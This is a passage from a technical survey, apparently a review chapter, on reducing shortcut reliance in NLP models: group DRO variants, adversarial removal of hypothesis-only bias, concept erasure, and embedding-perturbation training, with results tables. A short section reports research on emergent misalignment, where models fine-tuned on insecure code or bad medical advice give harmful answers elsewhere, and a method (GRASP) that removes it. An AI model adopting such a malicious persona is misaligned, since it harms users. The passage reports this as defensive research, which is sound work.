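|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 86.2 | 34.3 | 79.7 |
| Group DRO, matching groups | 77.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO, mismatched groups | 69.7 | 85.0 | 35.2 | 79.6 |
| GC-DRO, mismatched groups | 75.3 | 84.8 | 48.4 | 72.0 |

With mismatched groups, group DRO was no better than ERM. GC-DRO recovered most of the lost benefit, and on MultiNLI it gave more weight to negated pairs that are not contradictions. On the tweets, its average accuracy was 7.7 points below ERM's, and its worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 6.7 points). GC-DRO also helped when the groups came from an algorithm that clustered the tweets by meaning, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 45.1% against 34.3% for ERM. But the researchers chose all settings by accuracy on the correct groups in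 the validation data, so someone still had to know the shortcut.

### When one group's loss cannot fall

Mislabelled or ambiguous examples can keep a group's loss high whatever the model learns, and this can hide a shortcut in another group. For example, a dataset might have three groups, the largest with a loss of 0.2. The second, where a shortcut fails, has a loss of 0.9. The third has so many wrong labels that its loss is stuck at 1.0. (This is an extreme case, since guessing among three labels gives a loss of about 1.1.) Even if training cut the second group's loss to 0.3, the highest loss would still be 1.0, so fixing the shortcut would not improve the worst-group objective.

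The group weights have the same problem. With a step size of 0.5 and an example from every group at each step, the third group's weight grows by 5% per step relative to the second's, or nearly 150-fold over 100 steps if the losses stay the same. The second group would regain weight only if its loss rose above 1.0.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) produced this failure with much less noise in *Focus on the Common Good*. They trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Even a model that predicted every true label could not get its loss on those noisy labels below 0.50. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group, and its worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method. At each step, their method favours the group whose update would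 most reduce the average loss over all groups. This avoids the noisy group, but it does not directly minimise the worst-group loss.

A more direct remedy is to separate the two sources of loss. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, show that for the usual classification loss, a group's expected loss is the sum of two parts:

- the uncertainty about the label that remains even if one knows the input and the group
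- the average divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones

Training can reduce only the second part. One can therefore subtract an estimate of the lowest loss achievable in each group, L*_g, and minimise the highest excess:

min over θ of max over g of { L_g(θ) − L*_g }

If the lowest achievable losses in the example are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the excess losses are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. Weighting by excess loss therefore shifts the weight to the shortcut group. Oren and colleagues' baseline for each topic's difficulty was an early form of this adjustment.

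The difficulty is estimating L*_g. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimate it for groups of patients who have had different medical tests by training small models on each group separately and measuring the loss on held-out patients. An estimate that is too high understates the group's excess loss and gives the group too little weight, so they lower each estimate by a margin that is larger for small groups. An error that is the same for every group does no harm, because it doesn't change which group has the highest excess loss.

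This procedure would be useless for groups like those in MultiNLI, where every example in a group has the same label. A model trained only on entailed pairs with a negation word could reach zero loss by always answering "entailment", however noisy the labels were, so subtracting its loss would change nothing. The reference loss has to come from a model that has learned to tell the labels apart.

*Model Steering* (2025) subtracts an existing reference model's loss from the new model's loss on each example. According to its theory, a new model of the same kind can match a reference trained on m examples using on the order of √m examples. But if the reference relies on the shortcut, its loss will also be high where the shortcut fails. A reference loss of 0.8 on the second group above would leave an excess of only 0.1, which would hide the problem.

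Subtraction can also do slight harm when noise is not a problem. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), a method based on excess loss beat group DRO on the CelebA photographs after the researchers added different amounts of noise to the groups. Without added noise, the method's worst excess loss was slightly higher than group DRO's.

### When a group itself changes

Group DRO offers no protection against changes within a group, which are a particular risk when the group has few training examples.

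Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested Group DRO on CelebA, where blond men are the rare group. None of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split. Its average accuracy hardly changed (92.4% against 92.6%), so the average would not have revealed the failure.

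Their method uses an uncertainty set with two levels. The proportions of the groups can change freely, as in group DRO, and the examples in each group can also move by a limited distance:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ max over z′ of ℓ(z′, y) ], where ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε / √n_g

Here z(x) is the model's representation of the input just before the last layer, and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. At each step, the algorithm shifts an example's representation in the direction that most raises the loss, updates the group weights using this higher loss, and then trains on the shifted representation. The allowed shift is larger for smaller groups. On MultiNLI, it would be nearly seven times as large for entailed pairs with a negation word as for those without one.

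Jo and colleagues' method scored 72.1% on the worst group in the shifted CelebA test, 12.3 points above group DRO, and lost 1.1 points of average accuracy. Much of the drop in accuracy from the shift remains, since the method scored 90.4% on the original CelebA split. On Waterbirds, where the rare group contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in the test, the gain was 2.0 points. They tested only images and leave text to future work, because labels for changes within a group are harder to find for text.

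### When there are several shortcuts

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang show why with a model that has one core feature and two shortcuts, all equal to 1 in the only training example, where the answer is 2. The model with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Without the second shortcut, the remaining two weights must still sum to 2, so each rises to 1, making the model more sensitive to the first shortcut.

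A small effect of this kind appeared on CelebA, where a model had to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as shortcuts. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the original data, but by 1.8 points when the model had to be right whether or not its input showed earrings.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that removing one shortcut is most dangerous when the remaining shortcut is stronger. They trained image classifiers on objects with backgrounds, watermarks or both. Backgrounds hurt performance on new data the most, watermarks the least, and the combination fell in between. This suggests that removing the watermarks could make a model more dependent on the background, although they infer this from comparing different training sets.

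There is less evidence for language models. Paranjape and colleagues found that, on MultiNLI, group DRO with negation labels did not help against the word-overlap shortcut, but did not clearly increase reliance on it.

One solution is to define groups by every combination of label and shortcuts, but the number of groups doubles with each added shortcut. Three labels and ten shortcuts, each present or absent, make 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 groups, many of them with few or no examples. Overlapping groups are more manageable. If each group combines one label with the presence or absence of one shortcut, ten shortcuts need only 60 groups, and each example belongs to ten of them. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst-group algorithm that can handle overlapping groups. However, a model can do well in all 60 groups and still fail on a rare combination of shortcuts.

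### Does it make the better-served groups worse?

Another objection comes from fairness research, where the groups are often made up of people. If the aim is to make groups equal, one can achieve it by harming those that do better, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers could flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also raise some false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by flagging fewer white patients. This would make the two rates equal, but it would help nobody, and the system would miss more cancers among white patients.

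The objection is strongest against methods that require equal error rates, and group DRO does not require them. Diana and colleagues point out that a model with the lowest possible worst-group error leaves no group worse off than it would be under a model with equal errors. If the equal-error model is wrong 30% of the time in every group, the model with the lowest worst-group error is wrong at most 30% of the time in each group, and perhaps much less in some.

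However, the worst-group objective doesn't forbid levelling down either. It rates a model with group errors of 30% and 10% as no better than one with errors of 30% and 25%. Martinez and colleagues rule out the second model by considering only models that cannot be improved for one group without harming another. Diana and colleagues minimise the average error while keeping every group's error below a limit γ. Setting γ to the lowest achievable value breaks the tie in favour of the first model, and a slightly higher γ can improve average accuracy. In the example with two cues, raising the limit from 20% to 28% lowers the average error only from 20% to 19%, which few people would consider worthwhile. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar approach to fairness, in which a model must meet a minimum standard for every group, such as detecting a certain share of cancers.

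These replies concern the best possible models, which training may not find. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, on a dataset called Squares, group DRO raised accuracy in the rare groups from almost zero to about half but lowered it in the common ones. On another version of the dataset, the rare groups improved substantially while accuracy in the common groups stayed high. Because the rare groups gained, the first result is not pure levelling down, but it is unclear whether the common groups had to lose as much as they did. The danger is clearer when one group has irreducible loss. If that group's loss is stuck at 1.0, for example, every other group's loss can rise to 1.0 without changing the objective.

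Mittelstadt and colleagues also criticise reporting only the gap between groups, which can shrink because one group improved or because another got worse. Worst-group and average accuracy together are more informative, but a small group can still lose a lot without much effect on either. To reveal such losses in a toxicity filter, developers would need to publish accuracy before and after training for every group, such as comments about a particular religion or sexual orientation.

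## Can an adversarial classifier remove a shortcut from a model's representations?

Worst-group training changes how much each example counts, while adversarial training uses a classifier to try to remove a cue from the model's internal representation, so that nothing built on that representation can use it. In practice, the training removes only part of the information about the cue, and a new classifier can often recover much of the rest.

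### How gradient reversal works

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in 2015 to help models carry over from one kind of data to another. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, applied it to the artefacts in SNLI hypotheses. They used InferSent, an older model that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. Each training step works like this:

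1. The encoders turn the premise and the hypothesis into two vectors.
2. The main classifier predicts the label from both vectors.
3. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone, so it can beat guessing only by using artefacts.
4. Each classifier adjusts its own parameters to lower its own loss.
5. The adversary's gradient, which shows how to make its task easier, passes back towards the hypothesis encoder. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign on the way, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary's task harder.
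6. The encoder also receives the main classifier's gradient with its normal sign.

The combined loss is:

L = L_NLI + λ_Loss × L_Adv

Here L_NLI is the main classifier's loss and L_Adv is the adversary's. Both have a plus sign because the reversal happens only when the gradients flow back. A second weight, λ_Enc, scales the reversed gradient, so the hypothesis encoder in effect tries to lower:

L_NLI − λ_Loss × λ_Enc × L_Adv

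Raising λ_Loss gives the adversarial loss more weight in training both the adversary and the encoder, while λ_Enc changes its weight only for the encoder. Suppose slightly raising one number in the hypothesis vector would lower the main loss by 0.5 and the adversary's loss by 0.8. With both weights at 1, this would change the encoder's objective by −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, so training lowers the number instead, even though that hurts the main task. With λ_Enc reduced to 0.5, the change would be −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so training raises the number.

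In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), the same researchers derive this loss from a different task, guessing the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y. Artefacts in the hypothesis are no help there, because the model has to work out what the premise was. By Bayes' rule:

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

If the middle term is treated as a constant, the model should predict the label well from both sentences and badly from the hypothesis alone. The main classifier estimates the first term and the adversary estimates the last.

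The method works in a toy version of the problem. Belinkov and colleagues built premise-hypothesis pairs from letters, where the premise entails the hypothesis if their first letters match, and added a "c" to every entailed hypothesis in the training data. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test pairs without it. The adversarially trained model did the same when the adversarial loss had a low weight, but scored 100% when the weight was high.

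### Results on real data

On SNLI, the results were disappointing. The hard subset contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Accuracies are in %:

| Method | SNLI test | SNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InferSent | 84.22 | 68.02 |
| Adversarial classifier | 83.56 | 66.27 |
| Random premise swapping | 78.30 | 55.60 |

For some training pairs, premise swapping replaces the premise with a random one, keeps the original label and reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder. The method has no separate adversary. It penalises the model for predicting the original label when the premise gives no information about it. However, a neutral pair usually stays neutral after the swap, so the method can penalise correct answers.

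Accuracy on the hard subset fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if the adversarial classifier had made the model rely less on artefacts without otherwise harming it. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the hard subset may still contain artefacts. They also give a reviewer's alternative explanation, that the hypothesis vector lost useful information. They chose the adversarial weights by ordinary validation accuracy, which favours keeping the shortcut. But low weights probably don't explain the drop, because higher weights in their other paper lowered accuracy on the hard subset to 63.81%.

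Tests on other datasets were more encouraging. After training on SNLI, the model with an adversarial classifier beat ordinary InferSent on 9 of 12 test sets, though mostly by less than 2 points. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was on a dataset whose artefacts differ greatly from SNLI's.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, compared the adversary with simple reweighting. They searched SNLI for phrases that predict a label, and built their own hard subset of test pairs in which every such phrase points to the wrong label. Their reweighting gives more weight to training pairs without these phrases. When they combined it with the adversary, they also made the adversary concentrate on pairs that do contain them. Accuracies are in %:

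| Method | SNLI test | Their hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InferSent | 84.5 | 58.9 |
| Reweighting alone | 84.1 | 61.7 |
| Adversary alone | 81.6 | 59.9 |
| Both | 82.2 | 63.3 |
| Both, with weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 67.3 |

The adversary alone raised accuracy on hard pairs by 1.0 point but lowered overall accuracy by 2.9 points, while reweighting raised hard-pair accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4. The adversary helped mainly when it was given guidance about which pairs contain artefacts. Even then, the best version cut accuracy on easy pairs, where the phrases indicate the right label, from 97.2% to 78.2%.

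All these experiments use models that encode the premise and hypothesis separately. BERT encodes them together, so it has no vector that depends on the hypothesis alone. Liu and colleagues left such models to future work.

### A new classifier recovers the information

The main objection to the method is that the information may remain in the representations even when the adversary fails. Belinkov and colleagues froze the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and trained a new classifier on its output. The original adversary performed poorly, but the new classifier did nearly as well as a model trained from the start to predict labels from hypotheses.

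Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found this with tweets. They trained a small recurrent network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group. (For race, they used dialect labels that a program had assigned from the author's location and choice of words.) The adversary ended up at about 50%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. Its accuracy (in %) was:

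| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information about race but little of the information about gender and age.

An adversary can fail in this way because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose one number in the representation is positive for one group and negative for the other. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can swap the signs. The adversary's predictions are then wrong, although the representation contains exactly as much information as before. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder can learn the new signs because they no longer change.

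Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, stronger weights and several adversaries at once, but none of these removed the information completely. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment task. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task.

### Many adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had more success with up to 20 adversaries. Their objective is:

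min over encoder and main classifier of max over adversaries of { (1 − λ) L_NLI − (λ / n) Σ L_Adv,i }

Here n is the number of adversaries, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their combined weight. Dividing by n keeps that weight the same for any number of adversaries. The adversaries start from different random parameters, so a change in the encoder that defeats one might not defeat the others.

They also used a stricter test. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 fresh classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the highest accuracy that any of them reached (in %):

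| Numbers in the vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 57 | 53 |

A single adversary barely worked on the largest vectors, the size Belinkov and colleagues used. Larger vectors can probably store the same information in more places. Twenty adversaries worked much better, but a classifier could still predict the label with 53% accuracy, well above the 34% from always choosing the most common label.

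Both the adversaries and the fresh classifiers in this table are linear. When Stacey and colleagues used non-linear fresh classifiers, accuracy rose to 66% for vectors of both 512 and 2,048 numbers. Training against non-linear adversaries reduced it only to 60% and 62%, respectively. The method therefore made the information harder to extract but did not remove most of it.

Accuracy on SNLI's hard subset rose by 1.6 points with 20 adversaries, a statistically significant gain, and by 1.1 points with one, which was not significant. Across 13 test sets, the average gain was 2.5 points with 20 adversaries and 1.6 with one. Two of these sets account for about four-fifths of the total gain with 20 adversaries, so the typical gain is smaller than the average.

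The same comparison tested a product of experts, which makes the main model learn mostly from pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. This method doesn't try to remove anything from the representation, yet it gained 4.2 points on the hard subset. It lost 3.9 points on the ordinary test set, where 20 adversaries gained 0.8, and its average gain over all 13 sets was only 1.2 points. Still, the gain on the hard subset shows that a model can rely less on artefacts without erasing them.

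### What does leakage prove?

Researchers say that information leaks if a new classifier can recover it from the representation. A model may ignore a cue that a classifier can recover, so the test is informative mainly when recovery fails. If no classifier of a given kind can recover the cue, a model that predicts with that kind of classifier cannot rely on it.

In one control experiment, Belinkov and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of an encoder with random parameters, and it predicted the label from the hypothesis with 63.3% accuracy. The encoder had never been trained on NLI, so it couldn't have learned a shortcut. The information came from the words themselves, through word vectors taken from another model and left unchanged.

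A leak can also be specific to one dataset. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the experiments on gender and age with Elazar as a co-author. After adversarial training, the attackers still scored above chance on held-out tweets from the original dataset, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, most scores were close to 50%, and the one clear exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

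The attackers did hardly any better on new data when the encoder had no adversarial training, even though they then predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on the original dataset. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these attackers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere. They did not retest race. The race leak is harder to dismiss because Elazar and Goldberg had found that race could still be predicted with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had not seen.

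We can tell whether a model uses a cue only by changing the cue and checking whether the prediction changes, or by testing the model on examples where the cue fails. The small gains on SNLI's hard subset come from the second kind of test, so they are better evidence about adversarial training than the leaks are.

Complete removal may not be desirable in NLI. Given the premise "A man is doing tricks on a skateboard", the hypothesis "Nobody is doing tricks" is a contradiction because of the word "nobody". If the encoder removed all information about the negation, the main classifier could not use it to compare the sentences. The shortcut is predicting contradiction from the negation whatever the premise, but an adversary given only the hypothesis penalises the encoder for representing the word itself.

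### Adversaries in large language models

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which defends language models against jailbreaks and backdoors, describes a further weakness of gradient reversal. When the classifier recognises a cue easily, its loss is low and its gradient is small. With the usual loss, the gradient has strength 0.01 when the classifier is 99% sure of the correct answer, compared with 0.5 when it is 50% sure. Gradient reversal therefore pushes the encoder least when the cue is most obvious. Training the classifier and the language model in alternating phases worked better in the paper's experiments, though it is only a conjecture that small gradients explain the difference.

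Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also alternate between the two. A reward model scores responses after training on human preferences, and the aim is for it to work on a target domain without any preference labels, such as Korean text when all the labelled examples are in English. Their method, DIAL, adds two small networks to a language model, a reward head and a critic. Training has three parts:

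1. Freeze the language model and train the critic to give source texts higher scores than target texts. The difference between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.
2. Freeze the critic and train the language model to reduce this difference.
3. Train the reward head and the language model to score preferred responses above rejected ones in the source data.

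The first two parts form this game, where d is the critic's score:

min over language model of max over critic of { average d on source − average d on target − penalty }

Without the penalty, the critic could inflate the difference by making its scores change ever more steeply. The critic is trained only to tell the domains apart and, unlike the adversary in NLI, is never given the correct answer.

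Wu and Choudhury raised the average accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring from formal to messy text. These gains show better transfer, but they don't necessarily mean that the model relies less on a shortcut.

DIAL was tested against a shortcut in a separate odd-one-out task. Each example has five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model has to pick the odd one out. If every training example is mostly fruit, "not a fruit" is a perfect shortcut, but it fails when the main category is vegetables. A reward model trained only on the source category often did no better than guessing (20%) on other categories. DIAL learned the intended rule from the same labels plus unlabelled examples of the target category. The test used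 only 100 examples, and the shortcut was much cleaner than most real ones.

DIAL can also fail on this task. Suppose the source examples are fruits with one vegetable and the target examples are vegetables with one fruit. The language model can give fruits and vegetables similar representations, so that the critic can't distinguish the domains, while the reward head still learns the shortcut "not a fruit". Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, so that no simple swap of categories makes the domains match.

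### Erasing the concept or the correlation

Another approach edits the representations after training, which avoids the instability of training an encoder against an adversary. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes several such methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE finds a linear projection by least squares, and R-LACE optimises against a linear adversary.

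None of these protects against non-linear classifiers. Suppose a number in the representation is −2 or +2 for one group and −1 or +1 for the other, with each value equally common within its group. The number has no linear correlation with the group, but a classifier can identify the group every time by squaring it. Akbari and colleagues found that non-linear methods, including one that fine-tunes the model against an adversary, also left some of the attribute recoverable.

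Their own method, Obliviator, uses a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if two variables are completely independent. For the edited representation Z, the unwanted attribute S and the task label Y, the basic objective is:

min over Z of { HSIC(Z, S) − HSIC(Z, Y) }

Obliviator approaches this in many small steps, because one large step would probably destroy more useful information. It kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at each level of erasure, and it lost less accuracy on more capable language models, whose representations separate concepts better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that an autoencoder with two properties gives perfect protection against non-linear classifiers. The proof covers the whole population of possible examples, so it does not guarantee perfect erasure from a finite training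 set.

A typical test for these methods is to hide a person's gender while predicting their profession from a biography. Erasure suits this task because gender should play no part in the answer, but it does not suit negation in NLI, for the reason given above.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that one should therefore remove the spurious correlation and leave the concept in place. They study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. On their account, the examples share a malicious persona as well as a task, and the model learns both. Their method, GRASP, works as follows:

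1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weight matrices.
2. In each addition, find the strongest single pattern of change, given by two vectors u and v. Discard the fine-tuned model but keep these vectors.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the part of each gradient g that follows the pattern: g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ, where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how strongly g pushes in that direction.

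The model keeps what it had already learned about the concept, but fine-tuning cannot make it rely more on the concept along that direction. GRASP eliminated misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. It cut misalignment to about a fifth in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice.

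GRASP needs no labels for the concept, but it assumes that the unwanted signal pushes every example in the same direction and is stronger than the task signal. This is plausible if one persona appears throughout a dataset, but much less so for the negation shortcut, since few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word.

Another approach corrects the model's predictions without changing the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input with different values of the shortcut, then take a weighted average of the language model's predictions. If a filter gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic with one identity term and 30% with another, equal weights give 60% whichever term the comment contained. Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut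 has this form. However, the right weights depend on the training data, and in general one cannot work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test examples. Their method for choosing among several weightings performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut. It doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but it requires knowing which shortcut to vary and running the model several times for each prediction.

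## Does training on perturbed inputs reduce shortcuts or strengthen them?

In perturbation training, an adversary shifts the model's input slightly in whichever direction most raises the loss. This tends to make language models somewhat more accurate in general, and one set of experiments suggests that it also weakens the word-overlap shortcut. But theory and experiments on images suggest that it can strengthen shortcuts, because a model that relies on many cues, including spurious ones, is less sensitive to small shifts in any one of them.

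### Why text models perturb word embeddings

The objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the limit on its size, and f is the model. This objective minimises the loss at the worst point in a small neighbourhood around each example, rather than on the worst group as in group DRO. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that such a small shift cannot change the correct answer.

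Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers, which can fail when an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. Training on such images makes classifiers harder to fool but can make them less accurate on unaltered images. According to *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), that accuracy can drop by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections.

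Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Researchers can replace words with near-synonyms instead, but searching the possible combinations takes a lot of compute. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words with n possible substitutes for each has (n + 1)^m versions. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 60 million. Without human checks, it is also hard to be sure that a substitution keeps the label correct.

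Most methods therefore perturb the word embeddings. These vectors are continuous, so the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to shift them. The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to improve the model rather than to produce a convincing fake sentence. Zhu and colleagues perturb only the word embeddings, not the position embeddings.

### FreeLB, SMART and targeted adversarial training

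The standard way to find a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. Each step requires a full pass forwards and backwards through the model. FreeLB makes better use of these passes:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the word embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute two gradients of the loss, one for the model's parameters and one for the perturbation.
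3. Store the first gradient and use the second to make the perturbation more harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K stored gradients.
5. Update the parameters once, using the average of the stored gradients.

The parameter gradients are "free" because the backward pass that computes the perturbation's gradient also produces them, with almost no extra computation. In effect, the model trains on K perturbed versions of each example instead of only the last one. An earlier method updated the parameters after every step, so each perturbation was slightly out of date when the model trained on it. Zhu and colleagues also keep the same dropout mask (the random choice of which parts of the network to switch off) for all K steps, since otherwise each step would attack a different network.

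SMART, which Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, introduced, keeps the ordinary loss on the original example and adds a penalty for unstable predictions:

min over θ of average of { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ × max over δ of D(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) }

D measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The adversary searches for the shift that changes the prediction most, whether or not the prediction was right. This is called virtual adversarial training because the model's own prediction replaces the label. SMART also penalises each update for moving the model's predictions too far from those of its recent versions. This is meant to stop fine-tuning from erasing what the model learned in pretraining.

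Neither method aims at a particular wrong answer. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) add a target label to virtual adversarial training and leave out SMART's second component. They count how often the model confuses each correct label with each wrong one, and update the counts on every pass through the data. For each example, they draw a wrong label in proportion to these counts and shift the embeddings towards it. On MultiNLI, BERT often labels entailment and contradiction pairs as neutral, so the target for those pairs is usually "neutral".

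Virtual and targeted adversarial training need only one step per example, which roughly doubles training time. FreeLB typically needs two to five steps.

### Evidence for a benefit

Pereira and colleagues compared these methods on BERT-base. The GLUE column gives the average development-set score across a collection of language-understanding tasks, with a model trained separately for each task. For the other columns, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on other datasets. SciTail contains science questions, and MedNLI contains biomedical text. The GLUE average mixes several measures, and all other figures are accuracies in %.

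| Training | GLUE | HANS | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.5 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| FreeLB | 83.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 56.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 83.7 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 58.1 |
| Targeted adversarial | 84.2 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 60.6 |

With targeted training, BERT-base did about as well on GLUE as the much larger BERT-large did with standard training (84.0). In other work, Zhu and colleagues raised BERT-base's GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8, and Jiang and colleagues raised BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 85.6%. Language models thus seem to avoid the loss of accuracy that perturbation training causes in image classifiers.

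However, GLUE scores can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the test data are in-distribution and a model could even gain accuracy on them by relying more on a shortcut. MedNLI is a harder test because its subject is unfamiliar, but it was not designed to make a particular shortcut fail. Only HANS was designed that way. In half of its pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

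On HANS, accuracy rises by 6.6 points with FreeLB, 7.1 with virtual adversarial training and 10.4 with targeted adversarial training, which takes it from 55.4% to 65.8%. BERT models typically get about 98% of the entailed HANS pairs right. If these models did too, targeted training raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from about 13% to about 34%, and the model still gave the shortcut's answer on about two-thirds of them. The minimax training of Korakakis and Vlachos reached 72.8% overall.

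There is no obvious reason for small shifts in the embeddings to weaken a shortcut. In SMART and in targeted training, each number in an embedding moves by at most 0.00001, far too little to turn one word into another. A sentence pair with complete word overlap keeps both the overlap and its label after the perturbation, so the training data contain no new counterexamples. The smoothness penalty doesn't involve the label either. If BERT predicts contradiction with high confidence because of the word "never", the penalty stays low as long as its confidence is the same when the embeddings shift a little.

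Targeting doesn't obviously help either, because the tally reflects errors on the whole dataset, and pairs that break the overlap shortcut are a tiny part of it. One possible explanation is that smoother models generalise better from the few counterexamples already in the data, as Tu and colleagues found for pretrained models. Pereira and colleagues do not test this. They found that targeted training helped most on MultiNLI pairs whose label annotators disagreed about, which has no clear connection with word overlap.

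### How much HANS scores vary by chance

Some of the gains may simply be noise. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. But on the HANS pairs that break the broadest overlap pattern, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

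These models may have learned different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. Those that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Pereira and colleagues show that targeted training leads to a wider and flatter region of low loss, which often goes with better generalisation. But a model in a flat region has not necessarily learned to use word order.

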